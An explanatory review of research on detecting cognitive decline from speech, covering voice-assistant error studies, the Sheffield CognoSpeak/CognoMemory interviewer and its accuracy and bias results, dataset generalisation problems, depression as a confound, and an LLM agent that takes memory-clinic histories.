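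The numbers in this example are invented, but there is reason to expect the pattern. In *Investigating the Accessibility of Voice Assistants With Impaired Users* (2020), people with motor and cognitive difficulties tried to operate a television, lamps and a fan by voice. Their average accuracy was around 60%, and those with higher scores on a general cognitive test did better. *Determinants of technology adoption and continued use among cognitively impaired older adults* (2022), based on 16 interviews and a focus group in Belgium, identified cognitive ability as important to whether people keep using a technology after adopting it. According to research cited in the CHI paper, people who encounter errors early on are also less likely to use a system even if it later improves.

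Monitoring studies can show this loss by reporting results for everyone who received a device and recording why each person stopped using it. They should also report who never received one. If a study excludes people who can't say the wake word and doesn't report this, its published accuracy applies only to people who can.

### A month of errors in 15 homes

Voice assistants can fail in ways other than mistranscribing speech. Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, placed an Amazon Echo Dot for four weeks in each of 15 homes, where 19 people aged 66 to 94 lived. The researchers built a recorder that started when the Echo Dot's blue light came on and continued for ten seconds after it went off. It captured failed attempts and muttered reactions that Amazon's logs tend to miss.

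Of the 2,552 exchanges, 632 (25%) failed. In 406 of these, Alexa transcribed the words correctly but gave the wrong response, could not carry out the request or did not respond. Users caused 72 failures, mostly by saying "Alexis" instead of "Alexa". Speech recognition errors caused the other 154, so perfect transcription would have prevented only about a quarter of the failures.

Mahmood and colleagues counted 69 failures in which people were trying to stop a ringing reminder, often with a natural phrase such as "Thank you" or "I got it". When a medication reminder rang, one woman told Alexa, "I took my medicine", repeated it, and then tried "Cancel medicine". The reminder stopped only when she said "Cancel the alert". On another occasion she said, "I don't know what I am supposed to say to it".

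The researchers did not recruit participants for cognitive impairment or test their cognition, so the error rate for people with dementia could well be higher. But the study gives further reason to doubt that repeated requests, which Qi and colleagues associated with MCI, are a sign of decline. Mahmood's participants repeated themselves 373 times to recover from an error, more often than they used any other strategy.

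The error rate stayed between 20% and 30% in all four weeks, so people did not learn to avoid mistakes in that time, but learning may take longer than a month. Senette (2026), in *Interacting with Alexa*, followed one Italian adult with Down syndrome for nine months, and the share of commands she had to repeat after a failure fell from about 20% to below 10%. Someone with progressive memory loss may not improve in the same way. Monitoring software that treated repeated commands as a symptom would have recorded her growing skill with Alexa as an improvement in cognition.

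Newer assistants should handle phrases like "I took my medicine" better. Halfway through their study, Mahmood and colleagues added a way to talk to ChatGPT-3.5, a model several generations old, through Alexa. People in only four homes used it, but 69% of their 64 exchanges succeeded, compared with 57% of ordinary questions to Alexa. Many of the failures came from the surrounding Alexa software, including trouble ending the conversation. Amazon has since begun to build large language models into Alexa itself, which removes the extra step of going through Alexa to reach ChatGPT. Language models can also interpret some incomplete requests. When Alexa interrupted a woman who was asking why a dark room would help her sleep, ChatGPT could still process her question.

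### Who gets as far as using it?

In *Feasibility and Usage of a Virtual Assistant Device in Cognitively Impaired Homebound*, Nunez, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested an Alexa device with a screen among new clients of Meals on Wheels, a charity that delivers food to older people at home. The charity's staff referred 201 clients with signs of cognitive impairment, of whom 112 declined and 37 were ineligible. The other 52 enrolled, and 34 finished.

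Not all of this loss was due to the technology. Participants received only meals for the first six weeks, and seven dropped out before anyone installed a device. Of the 45 who remained, 11 left during the 12 weeks with Alexa. The paper does not give their reasons.

Of those who stayed, 88% found Alexa enjoyable after six weeks and 68% found it easy to use. By the end, significantly more said they could get it to do what they wanted. This could reflect practice, but people who found Alexa difficult may also have been more likely to leave, which would raise the remaining group's scores even if no one improved.

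Nunez and colleagues also gave people a lot of help. They set up the device in each home, taught people how to use it, dealt with faults and, for the first 12 weeks of the trial, telephoned everyone twice a week. They credit this support for much of the success. Their other findings are weaker evidence for Alexa. Depression scores fell after the device arrived but rose again in the final phase, when Alexa took over the twice-weekly questions from the staff. Without a separate control group, it is impossible to tell how much of the earlier benefit came from the device and how much from the calls.

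Monitoring by voice assistant can exclude people who have no internet access at home. *Using Smart Speaker Technology for Health and Well-being in an Older Adult* (McCloud, 2022) describes a three-month study of 39 residents of subsidised housing in Georgia, all with incomes of $35,000 or less. Only 22 had internet access at home. A programme that relied on residents' own connections would have missed the other 17, but the researchers arranged access for them. Eleven people gave up the speaker at the end of the study, three of them because they could not keep the connection they had used during it.

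The same residents had trouble with timing and hearing. Some paused too long after the wake word or spent the available time phrasing a polite request, so the device stopped listening. Five had difficulty with the volume, often because of a loud air conditioner, and received an extra loudspeaker. These problems occurred without cognitive impairment, since McCloud describes screening out people with cognitive concerns. Hearing may be a bigger obstacle among people with dementia. A clinician interviewed for *Cognitive Reablement Using Digital Voice Assistants for People Living With Dementia or* (2026) said that many patients have significant hearing loss and often forget their hearing aids.

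People with MCI have raised many of these points themselves. *Examining Technology Perspectives of Older Adults With Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Bizilj Schmidt, Isbel and colleagues, 2025) reviews 83 studies of what people with MCI think of technology meant for them. Participants asked for fewer passwords and trigger words to remember, and for speech with adjustable speed, volume and accent. They worried about cost, slow connections and unreliable equipment. Only a handful of the studies involved conversational agents, and 61 had fewer than 20 participants, so the review is more useful for identifying problems than for estimating how common each one is.

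It also reports that some participants thought the technology would suit other people, because using it would advertise their own decline. One said of a remote-care system, "But so far, I can manage by myself at home". Better engineering can't remove this reason for refusing, and an older person who is anxious about memory loss may turn down a memory monitor because of it. Doctors who worry about excluding patients, a concern covered in a later section, should therefore also consider people who own the right equipment but don't want it used this way.

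### Which remedies have researchers tested?

The clearest evidence is for using a better recogniser. The CHI study ran the same recordings through two versions of Whisper and found a much smaller gap with the larger one. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* proposes training recognisers on speech from people with cognitive impairment and then adapting them to each user, who would read a few phrases during set-up and again from time to time.

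Earlier studies found that personal adaptation reduces errors for people with other kinds of atypical speech, but the CHI researchers did not test it for dementia. They suggest starting with the recordings from their study, in which everyone reads the same 30 sentences. A recogniser trained on these recordings might improve more on those sentences than on ordinary requests. Adaptation could also interfere with monitoring. If the recogniser keeps adjusting to a voice that is becoming less clear, the error rate may stay the same while the person gets worse.

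An obvious remedy is to make the device wait longer before cutting a speaker off, and Alexa already has a setting for this. Mahmood and colleagues switched it on in every home, so they had nothing to compare it with. Even with it on, Alexa captured only part of the request on 29 occasions. A longer wait also delays every reply and gives the microphone more time to pick up the television. Researchers could test the setting fairly easily by switching it on and off in alternate weeks. The AI interviewer discussed in a later section also has silence limits, which involve the same trade-off.

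The CHI researchers also suggest letting users or care partners correct transcripts afterwards, without the pressure of a live exchange. The software would pick out doubtful transcripts and play the original audio alongside them. A similar arrangement has worked for captions, with hearing people correcting errors for deaf and hard-of-hearing users, but the researchers did not try it with people who have dementia. A user with memory loss may not remember what they asked for, so much of the work would fall to the care partner, who would also hear the recordings. Many people have nobody to do this. In the Meals on Wheels trial, for example, at most ten participants had a caregiver.

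Having the device ask for clarification when it misunderstands looks promising, but the evidence is weak. In Mahmood's study, conversations recovered from errors more often when Alexa asked a follow-up question than when users had to fix the problem themselves. But Alexa asked one after only 29 of the 632 errors, mostly when someone had left a request unfinished, and those errors may have been the easiest to fix.

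Several studies have included help with set-up without testing it separately. *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program Delivered via Digital Voice* (2026) describes a pilot trial with 30 people who had dementia or MCI. Those assigned to the Alexa programme chose their goals with a psychologist and a care partner, and researchers entered the programme into the software. A fair test would give everyone the same device and vary only the amount of set-up help.

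Finally, a device could start the exchange itself or offer a button, so that users don't have to remember a wake word. A care partner in the co-design study asked whether Alexa could begin on its own, like an alarm. In Senette's case study, the participant completed the requested task after about 95% of 1,350 spoken prompts, an encouraging result, but from one person without dementia. Buttons and touchscreens can also help people whose speech the device often gets wrong. However, tapping an answer leaves no speech to analyse for monitoring, and the people most likely to tap may be those whose speech has changed most.

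## CognoSpeak: a memory assessment held by an on-screen interviewer

A team at the University of Sheffield built an on-screen interviewer that asks everyone the same 14 questions in the same order, whereas researchers studying everyday Alexa commands have to work with whatever people say. More than 2,000 people across the UK have now taken part, at home, in clinics or in community centres.

*CognoSpeak* (Pahar, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system intended for people who are worried about their memory. It is meant to distinguish those with signs of cognitive decline, who need a specialist, from those whose trouble has another cause, such as depression or anxiety. The team has since renamed the system CognoMemory.

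### A session from start to finish

The participant opens a web page on a laptop or tablet, gives consent and chooses one of four interviewers, two men and two women of different ages and ethnic backgrounds. The interviewers are avatars that follow a script, so the wording and time limits never vary. The device records sound and video.

The first three questions cover motivation, the state of the participant's memory and how concerned they are about it. Five memory questions follow, including what the participant did over the weekend, what has been in the news, and which school they went to and how old they were when they left. The participant then answers a question on cognitive functioning and does two one-minute fluency tasks, naming as many animals as possible and then as many words as possible beginning with P. Next, they describe two pictures. One is the "Cookie Theft" drawing, a standard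 test picture in which children take cookies from a jar while a sink overflows. Finally, they read aloud a 129-word passage.

The whole session takes about ten minutes, according to *Mixed-methods feasibility study of a community-based model to improve equity and efficiency*, a plan for a study that will offer the assessment as an optional activity.

The tasks test different abilities. Naming animals relies on knowledge of word meanings, while finding words beginning with P depends more on planning and control. The weekend question requires recent memory, and the school question requires much older memory. But the software has no record of anyone's weekend, so it can't check whether an answer is true, and someone who fluently describes a weekend from two years ago might do well.

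According to the 2025 paper, fewer than 6% of users needed help and 3.5% disliked using the system. These figures are encouraging, but they include only people who got as far as using it.

### How an answer becomes a classification

Software first transcribes the recording. Pahar and colleagues compared two ways of classifying people. The first applied conventional classifiers to measurements of the sound of the voice. The second applied a small language model, such as DistilBERT, to the transcript. The model was already trained on a large amount of general English text, and the researchers trained it further on transcripts from people with known diagnoses. They classified each task separately and took the majority classification as the overall result.

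Samanta (2026), in *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection*, used a simpler word-counting model, which makes it easier to see which words in a transcript influence the classification. In descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture, words such as "window", "sink" and "overflowing" counted towards a healthy classification, while "going", "okay" and "happening" counted towards Alzheimer's disease. This fits the vaguer speech that doctors hear from people with the disease. "Chair" also counted towards Alzheimer's, for no obvious reason, and a model trained on 166 recordings will probably pick up some chance patterns.

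The 2025 study tested 126 people: 12 with dementia, 51 with MCI and 63 healthy volunteers. Using transcripts of four tasks, the best model reached an F1 score of 0.873 for distinguishing people with dementia or MCI from healthy volunteers. The best model using only sound reached 0.723 on the same tasks. The Cookie Theft description alone scored 0.871, so adding the weekend question, the school question and animal naming made almost no difference.

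The model recognised 10 of the 12 people with dementia and 41 of the 51 with MCI, and wrongly flagged five of the 63 healthy people. That gives a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 92.1%. (The paper gives 83.3% for MCI and 80.4% for dementia, but only the reverse fits whole numbers of people.)

The healthy volunteers were 59 years old on average and the other participants 70, which is a serious weakness because a transcript can easily reveal a person's age. Britain raised its minimum school-leaving age from 15 to 16 in 1972, so a typical patient in this sample could have left at 15, but a typical healthy volunteer could not. A model that learned to treat "I left at fifteen" as a sign of impairment would have done quite well on the school question without detecting anything about memory.

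### The newest results

Most people who use the system come from volunteer websites and social media, and the researchers rely on them to report their own diagnoses. Some may report an old diagnosis of MCI when they have since developed dementia, and others may not know they are impaired. In *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels* (October 2026), Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues tried to correct these self-reported labels before training their models.

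The 720 people in the training group had also done eight computer tasks measuring attention, planning and memory. In the version that worked best, the researchers ignored the reported diagnosis and used the memory score:

- more than 2.5 standard deviations below the healthy average: dementia
- between 1.5 and 2.5 below: MCI
- anything higher: healthy

The healthy group averaged about 110 points. The published dementia cut-off of about 77 implies a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) of about 13, which puts the MCI cut-off near 90. If a person had a MoCA score, it overrode the result.

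The researchers tested the models on 150 other people who had clinical diagnoses: 23 with dementia, 50 with MCI and 77 healthy. They measured performance with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each group. With all the questions combined, the new labels raised macro F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 for separating impaired from healthy people, and from 0.60 to 0.68 for telling all three groups apart.

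Better labels, rather than a better model, produced an improvement large enough to take seriously. But the labels still have a weakness, because no memory cut-off could separate dementia from MCI. In the training group, people with dementia averaged 79 points on the memory tasks and people with MCI averaged 77. This is consistent with Altuna's argument that daily function is the real dividing line, and it may help explain why the three-group score remains low.

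Another odd result is that the first question, on motivation, separated impaired from healthy people better than any other, and its score of 0.87 beat that of all the questions combined. If the question is about why people are taking the assessment, a patient might well mention a memory clinic, and the model would then be detecting the referral rather than impairment. The team could check this by removing any mention of doctors, clinics or diagnoses from the answers and testing again.

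The published scores also appear to come from the best pairing of speech recogniser and language model for each question, chosen from three of each. If the researchers chose those pairings using the same 150 people, the scores will be somewhat too high. Age is still a problem, since the people with dementia averaged 78, those with MCI 74 and the healthy group 69.

The main comparison groups MCI with dementia, which makes the task easier and doesn't show how well the system detects MCI alone. In earlier work that the 2025 paper cites, members of the Sheffield team separated 50 people with MCI from 50 healthy people with an F1 of 81.2%. Another team, with 387 people with MCI and 410 healthy people, reached an accuracy of only 62% to 69%.

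### PROCESS-2: recordings that other teams can test

The Sheffield team has released part of its collection, so researchers elsewhere can check some of this work. *PROCESS-2* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) describes about 21 hours of recordings from 400 people: 50 with dementia, 150 with MCI and 200 healthy. Each person completed one session with the CognoMemory interviewer through a web browser. The release contains three tasks: naming animals, naming words beginning with P, and describing the Cookie Theft picture. Researchers have to apply for access because a voice can identify the speaker even after names are removed.

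The three groups in PROCESS-2 have similar average ages (74, 71 and 73), which fixes one fault of the 2025 sample. Clinicians made the diagnoses without seeing the speech results. However, only 24 of the 200 healthy people have a score from a standard cognitive test, so a few of them may have undiagnosed impairment.

The team set aside 80 people for testing and published baseline scores. The best F1 score was 0.85 for separating impaired from healthy people and 0.59 for separating all three groups. The table shows how the best three-group model, which used transcripts of the animal task, classified each person.

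| Clinical diagnosis | Classified as healthy | Classified as MCI | Classified as dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (40 people) | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| MCI (30 people) | 7 | 16 | 7 |
| Dementia (10 people) | 1 | 3 | 6 |

If any classification other than healthy counts as a positive result, the model flagged nine of the ten people with dementia and 23 of the 30 with MCI, but it also flagged a quarter of the healthy people. If 1,000 older people took this test, 200 with MCI and 800 healthy, the model would correctly flag about 153 and wrongly flag about 200. The figures for dementia are very uncertain. The model correctly classified six of the ten people with dementia as having it, and the Wilson confidence interval for that proportion runs from 31% to 83%.

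Both baseline scores also depend on manual transcripts, which a home service would not have. When the researchers used Whisper's transcripts of the Cookie Theft task instead, the best model's F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.64. The drop was smaller, to 0.80, when they combined all three tasks. Samanta also found that a better version of Whisper raised accuracy from 73.5% to 78.5%. These results are evidence against the previous section's idea that transcription errors help a detector.

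But hand-typed transcripts may have an unfair advantage because some contain speaker labels, such as "Pat:" for the patient and "Oth:" for someone helping. Helpers are probably more common in sessions with impaired people, and the researchers do not report removing the labels before training. A model could have learned to associate a second speaker with dementia.

### Other speakers

The Sheffield team also tested the system on people unlike those it was trained on, and it performed poorly. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) reports on 202 healthy people from Somali, Chinese and South Asian communities in Sheffield and Bradford who answered the 14 questions in English. The software classified 33.2% of them as impaired, compared with 13.2% of 219 healthy people who spoke only English.

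The gap between the groups appeared in models that used words, mainly on two memory questions, the fluency tasks and the reading passage. Models that used only the sound of the voice showed no significant gap, although they were less accurate overall. Poor transcription does not seem to explain the gap, because the recogniser that supplied the transcripts made about as many errors with one group as with the other.

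The true gap may be larger. Each model's training data included other people from the community it was tested on, all of them healthy. That should have made the models more likely to classify such speakers as healthy, yet they flagged a third of those tested as impaired. The study could not measure how often the system misses impairment in multilingual people, because those with impairment did not speak enough English to complete the assessment. The October study left out multilingual participants, so its 0.83 does not apply to them.

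### Other microphones, and the trouble with clean speech

Much of this field relies on one collection, the Pitt recordings, first described in 1994. It contains 552 descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture, 309 of them by people with Alzheimer's disease. Organisers of later research competitions selected smaller sets from it, ADReSS and ADReSSo, which they balanced for age and sex and removed background noise from.

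Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, tested whether this cleaning helps. They trained models on each version, then tested them on unused recordings from the same version and on the Lu recordings, a separate collection of 56 descriptions of the same picture. Models trained on the cleaned sets generally did better on recordings from their own version but worse on the Lu recordings. The model trained on the original, noisy Pitt recordings had the best result on Lu, an F1 of 0.745.

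The original set is also larger than ADReSS and ADReSSo, which could explain part of its advantage. To address this, Sun and colleagues applied five noise-removal programs to the original recordings. Training on cleaned speech and testing on uncleaned speech gave worse results. Cleaning both the training and test speech recovered some of the loss, but no combination beat using uncleaned speech for both.

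One likely reason is that noise removal alters the voice as well as the background. It can smooth the sound and leave small distortions, and a model may come to depend on these. The organisers never published their cleaning methods, so nobody can clean a new recording exactly the same way. With only 56 test recordings, each one changes accuracy by almost two percentage points, so small differences between methods mean little. The overall pattern is more convincing because it held for three kinds of model.

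This matters for a test that people take on their own devices. Phones and browsers often suppress noise automatically, each in its own way, and a software update could change how someone's voice sounds in the recording from one session to the next. A system that depends mainly on words would be less affected, as long as the transcripts stayed equally accurate.

The shared origin of these datasets also weakens some claims about generalisation. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalizable Cognitive Impairment Detection with Speech-Based Multimodal Large Language Models*, report 92.4% accuracy on ADReSS and ADReSSo combined, and also trained on one set and tested on the other. They describe the two as having distinct speakers, but Sun and colleagues trace both to Pitt. Unless someone has removed the overlap, the same person could be in the training data and the test data. Even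 with no overlap, both sets use the same picture and come from the same recording project. The October CognoMemory study has a milder version of this problem, because it counts Pitt and ADReSS as two of its three external tests. The third is PROCESS-2, which the same team collected with the same interviewer.

### Other tasks

A model that relies on words such as "sink" and "cookie" cannot assess someone talking about their weekend. Vaish and colleagues, whose Alexa recordings are described earlier, argue that the choice of task largely determines how well speech can reveal early decline.

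Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech*, tested this with a large language model that processes audio without a transcript. After training, it correctly classified 89.3% of people on recordings from ADReSS and ADReSSo. The researchers then recorded 166 people at two Beijing hospitals naming animals, describing two pictures and talking about their own lives. When trained and tested on each task separately, the same model was correct between 50.7% and 63.8% of the time.

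The comparison is slightly unfair because the Beijing recordings have three groups rather than two. But the model reached 85.7% on another Chinese collection with three groups. The Beijing recordings were harder, perhaps because they included a larger share of people with MCI. Talking about one's own life gave the best result of the four tasks.

To test generalisation directly, Cui and colleagues trained one model on the older collections plus the personal talk from Beijing, and tested it on the three Beijing tasks it had not seen. It scored 53.8% on animal naming, 55.0% on one picture and 57.6% on the other. Models trained on those tasks had scored 55.3%, 50.7% and 55.3%. What the model learned did carry over to new tasks, but its accuracy was too low for clinical use. A vote across all four tasks reached 70%, which supports the Sheffield team's decision to ask many different questions.

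The model also generates an explanation of each classification. Clinicians rated whether explanations were relevant and supported by the recording, but they did not judge whether the classification was right. A doctor could therefore receive a sensible description of someone's hesitations alongside a wrong classification.

### Why healthy volunteers make a test look good

Nearly everyone a memory clinic sees has noticed a problem. Some have early dementia, and others have symptoms from another cause, such as depression. Studies that compare people with diagnosed dementia to healthy volunteers test a distinction that clinics rarely have to make, and they leave out most of the people in between, who are the hardest to classify.

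Depression could cause many more false alarms. Suppose a clinic sees 100 people, half of them with MCI or dementia. At the sensitivity and specificity of the 2025 study, CognoSpeak would correctly flag about 40 people and wrongly flag four. If a third of the 50 people without impairment were depressed, and depression slowed their speech enough for the software to flag half of them, the false alarms would rise to about 11. The assumption that half would be flagged is invented, but testing healthy volunteers can't show whether it is true.

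All 77 healthy people in the October test came through clinical services, but the researchers do not report whether any of them had gone there because of memory problems. If they were patients' partners, for example, the comparison would be no harder than before.

Other teams have tried harder comparisons. *Measuring Cognitive Status from Speech in a Smart Home Environment* (2021) cites a study that distinguished, with 90% accuracy, people with progressive dementia from people with functional memory disorders, whose memory complaints do not come from a degenerative disease. This is much closer to the distinction clinics have to make. *Reading between the Lines* (2026) uses interviews with 154 people who came to a German clinic for dementia screening, and takes its unimpaired group from the same patients. The Sheffield team could also take its unimpaired group from clinic patients, since it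 already recruits through memory clinics.

### Telling depression from dementia

Depression is the most important of these other causes because it is so common among clinic patients. TH Nürnberg's *memory consultation* page reports that around a third of patients referred to specialist centres for a dementia diagnosis have a depressive disorder. Young, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Speech Accurately Detect Depression in Patients With Comorbid Dementia?*, report that about 15.9% of people with dementia also have major depression. Mistaking either condition for the other is serious, as depression often responds to treatment.

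Ehghaghi, Rudzicz and Novikova report in *Data-driven Approach to Differentiating between Depression and Dementia from Noisy Speech* that few studies have tried to tell the two conditions apart by speech. Braun, Bayerl and colleagues (2023) observed in *Classifying Dementia in the Presence of Depression* that most work had compared dementia with healthy ageing, using picture descriptions from a single collection.

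In *Disentangling Depression from Cognitive Decline in Elderly Speech Using Concurrent Clinical Assessments*, Jeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) recorded 89 Korean speakers with MCI over three years and tested their mood and cognition alongside. Of seven groups of sound measurements, only formants were still linked to depression after the researchers allowed for cognition. Formants are the resonances of the mouth and throat that distinguish one vowel from another. Pitch, which depression researchers often use, showed no link.

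This suggests that software might one day separate the two, but it is far from being a usable test. The study looked for depression only in people with MCI, so it does not show whether a dementia detector would wrongly flag a depressed person with normal cognition, which is the error that matters most for CognoSpeak's intended use.

Asking people about their mood is the obvious alternative, and the Sheffield team gives some participants standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety. In a conference abstract also titled *CognoSpeak*, Pahar, Tao and colleagues (2025) write that the system can track mood and anxiety. But the team's accuracy studies so far do not report false alarms separately for people with depression. Because the questionnaires are already completed, this analysis would take fairly little work, and it is probably the most useful one the team could publish next.

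Depression questionnaires can also mislead, because dementia itself can cause apathy, poor concentration and other signs of depression. Queensland Brain Institute's *Refining depression screening for people living with dementia* (2026) describes a ten-question version of a common depression scale that leaves out the items most affected by this overlap. Such a scale would suit a study of speech in people who may have both conditions.

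### What repeated sessions could add

Comparing people with their own earlier sessions could most help those who are assessed least accurately from a single session. If a healthy Somali speaker's English word choice looks unusual in March, it will probably look much the same in September, and only a change would be of interest.

Some of the questions suit repetition better than others. People will have new answers about the weekend and the news each time. Describing the same Cookie Theft picture repeatedly could let practice hide a decline, as it can with ordinary memory tests, and the answer about school will become rehearsed too. For regular use, the system would need a stock of pictures, letters and categories of equal difficulty, but it has only one fixed set.

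No published CognoSpeak study has yet tracked the same people over time. PROCESS-2 contains one session per person. In 2025 the team wrote that it was inviting participants back and would investigate long-term monitoring, and in October 2026 it still listed this as future work. The 2025 paper cites another group's study, in which people with MCI or Alzheimer's disease declined faster than others on digital speech tests over six months. That finding is a reason to try repeated testing with CognoSpeak, but it is not yet known whether its scores stay steady in people whose cognition has not changed. A later section, on automated calls, explains how researchers measure this.

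There may be demand for using CognoSpeak between check-ups. Braun, Illingworth and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptability of an automated language‐based cognitive assessment*, interviewed ten people with MCI about the system, which they see as a possible alternative to waiting for the next check-up. In *Using artificial intelligence (CognoSpeak™) in memory assessments*, covered in a later section, general practitioners mostly discussed it as a single test before or after a referral. The evidence so far also comes entirely from single sessions, and most of it from easier comparisons than a doctor would face.

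## An agent that takes the patient's history for a specialist

The neurologist Andrew Breithaupt, the computer scientist Nayoung Choi and their colleagues at Emory University in Atlanta built an agent that interviews a patient, often together with a spouse or adult child, before an appointment at a memory clinic. A specialist can then read what they said. Unlike CognoSpeak, which uses a conversation to classify the patient, the agent gives no diagnosis, score or recommendation.

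### Why a risk score can add work

Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* that a classifier alone adds to the burden on clinics. Everyone it flags still needs a doctor to confirm or reject the result and then look for the cause. Waits at American memory clinics already average more than a year, and a projection cited in the paper puts them above 40 months by 2027. Doctors also cannot check a classification based on patterns no human can hear, so they may ignore it.

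The work a flag creates depends on what happens next. If 16% of flagged patients are impaired, as in the Psychiatric News estimate for software that analyses clinic visits, a specialist who saw them all would see about five people without impairment for every one with it. The researchers behind that software suggested that a clinician or staff member first give flagged patients a brief test such as the MoCA. That would spare specialists many false alarms, but they would still have to find out why the remaining patients are impaired.

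The Emory team wants its agent to shorten that last job. The agent doesn't help people who have never mentioned their memory to a doctor, but a classifier might identify some of them.

### The script, and a worked example

The interview covers about 30 topics, including memory, language, personality and movement. Dementia specialists developed the questions from an existing clinical toolkit. Each topic has a main question and three or four follow-ups that depend on the answers. An early version consisted mostly of yes/no questions, and the first five participants gave very short answers. The team therefore rewrote it to begin with open questions, as a clinician would.

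The memory topic shows how the branching works. The agent asks whether the patient has noticed any recent memory problems. Suppose a retired teacher says yes. The agent asks for an example, and she describes missing a lunch with a friend. It then asks whether she misplaces things or relies more on notes, and whether she forgets recent conversations or repeats questions. Finally, it asks how long the problems have lasted and whether they have made any activities harder.

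If she says her memory is fine, the agent checks that she understood by naming the same difficulties: misplacing things, relying on notes, forgetting recent events and repeating questions. If her husband, sitting beside her, says that she asks him the same thing several times a day, the agent asks for an example. If they both say no, it goes on to the next topic.

The second check is sensible because people with memory loss may not be aware of it. But for patients who at first deny a problem, this branch ends with the example and omits the questions about how long the trouble has lasted and whether it affects daily tasks. The question about daily tasks matters because daily function separates MCI from dementia. The agent asks about everyday activities elsewhere in the interview, which may fill the gap.

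The agent runs on Claude 3.5, a large language model now several generations old. Whisper transcribes the speech, and a synthetic voice reads the replies. The model's instructions are to act as an empathetic neurologist, speak to the patient, accept answers from either person, and steer a wandering conversation back only once per question.

The agent waited up to 5 seconds in silence before speaking, or 10 after a question that needed a longer answer, to avoid cutting off someone who was searching for a word. It took about 50 to 65 turns per interview, so a 5-second wait each time would add four to five and a half minutes. The researchers adjusted the timing as they watched people use the system, but did not compare different waits. The screen showed when the agent was listening. On a telephone, without a screen, 10 seconds of silence could sound like a dropped call.

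### Comparing the agent with specialists

The study analysed 30 adults with suspected cognitive impairment from a degenerative brain disease, all patients at one clinic. On average, they were 72 years old and had nearly 16 years of education; the youngest was 47. Eighteen brought a relative or someone else who knew them well. The patient and companion sat together in front of a laptop in a private room while a member of the research team watched from the side.

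Later the same day, or up to three months afterwards, a specialist interviewed the patients in the usual way without knowing the agent's questions or their answers. The researchers obtained usable recordings of both interviews for 25 of the 30 patients. A neurologist and a trained annotator read both transcripts and marked each symptom as present, absent, unclear or never discussed. They used the two transcripts together to agree on whether the patient most likely had each symptom.

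Sensitivity and specificity here were calculated for symptoms rather than people. The agent's interviews picked up 83.5% of the symptoms that were present by the agreed standard (sensitivity), and no symptom that the reviewers judged absent appeared as present in the agent's transcripts (100% specificity). Neither figure measures how well the agent detects dementia, because it did not classify anyone and the study included no healthy people whom it could have wrongly flagged.

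The perfect specificity also depends on the choice of standard. A conference abstract on 25 patients by Breithaupt, Nelson and colleagues, *A Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias*, used the specialist's interview alone as the standard and reported 82% sensitivity and 91% specificity. Specificity was below 100% because some patients reported a symptom to the agent but denied it to the specialist. When the reviewers considered both transcripts, they no longer counted any of these reports as the agent's errors.

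They may have been right, since a patient might admit to hallucinations in one conversation and deny them in another. But this meant that the agent was judged partly against its own transcript. The researchers had no third source, such as a relative speaking alone, so a symptom that both interviews missed could not count against either.

### Two ways of giving the model its script

The model received all the topics at once for half the participants. For the other half, it received one topic at a time and had to produce a set phrase to get the next. The table compares the two versions with the specialists. The rates for unraised symptoms and unclear answers are medians across 21 symptoms that the clinic considers especially important.

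| Measure | One topic at a time | Whole script at once | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.6% | 78.7% | Not reported |
| Symptoms never discussed | 18.2% | 8.3% | 30.4% |
| Unclear answers | 9.1% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Median length | 62 minutes | 39 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Patient's words per turn | 39.5 | 31.8 | 13.1 |

When given one topic at a time, the agent asked better follow-up questions and more often corrected its misunderstandings. However, it sometimes got stuck because it failed to produce the phrase that moved it to the next topic, or skipped topics because it produced the phrase too often. When given the whole script, it covered more topics but tended to ask several questions in one turn. It once asked about changes in empathy and then, without waiting for an answer, asked whether the patient had become more open to scams.

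The difference in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, since it rests on 11 interviews of one kind and 12 of the other. A newer model would probably manage the changes of topic better. The simple limit on turns per topic that Breithaupt and colleagues suggest would probably help too.

With both versions combined, the agent left a median of 13.0% of the important symptoms undiscussed, compared with 30.4% for specialists. The share of unclear answers was similar (13.0% for the agent and 16.7% for specialists). The agent covered more partly because it is scripted to ask about everything, while specialists choose what to ask. A neurologist who has just heard a typical account of Alzheimer's disease may reasonably skip some questions. The researchers acknowledge this and have not yet tested whether discussing the extra symptoms improves care.

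Agreement varied widely by symptom, with sensitivity ranging from 40% to 100% among the 18 symptoms that had at least five cases. The researchers do not name the symptoms with the lowest sensitivity. The samples were so small that most of the confidence intervals were more than 40 percentage points wide, so a ranking would mean little. But doctors would need a reliable ranking before using the agent. If it often missed hallucinations, for example, they would still need to ask about them even when the patient had denied them in the transcript.

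Eleven of the 30 agent interviews ended early. In seven, the agent mistook something in the conversation for a request to stop. Two patients gave up after more than an hour, and staff stopped two interviews so that patients could get to their appointments. If the overall median of 46 minutes includes these interviews, a complete one would usually take longer. At home, no researcher would be there to notice that the agent had ended the interview too soon.

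### What patients liked and relatives left out

Nineteen participants filled in a questionnaire about the agent, and most rated it well on all six items, including ease of use and overall satisfaction. One wrote, "I appreciate she doesn't interrupt and gave us time to talk." Another liked not having the pressure of answering to a person. Participants complained about repeated questions, being asked several questions at once, unexplained terms such as "activities of daily living", and the system freezing twice. A few gave very low marks for the time it took or for how well it helped them describe their symptoms.

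Eleven people did not fill in the questionnaire. If many of them were also among the 11 whose interviews ended early, the ratings would come mainly from people who had completed their interviews.

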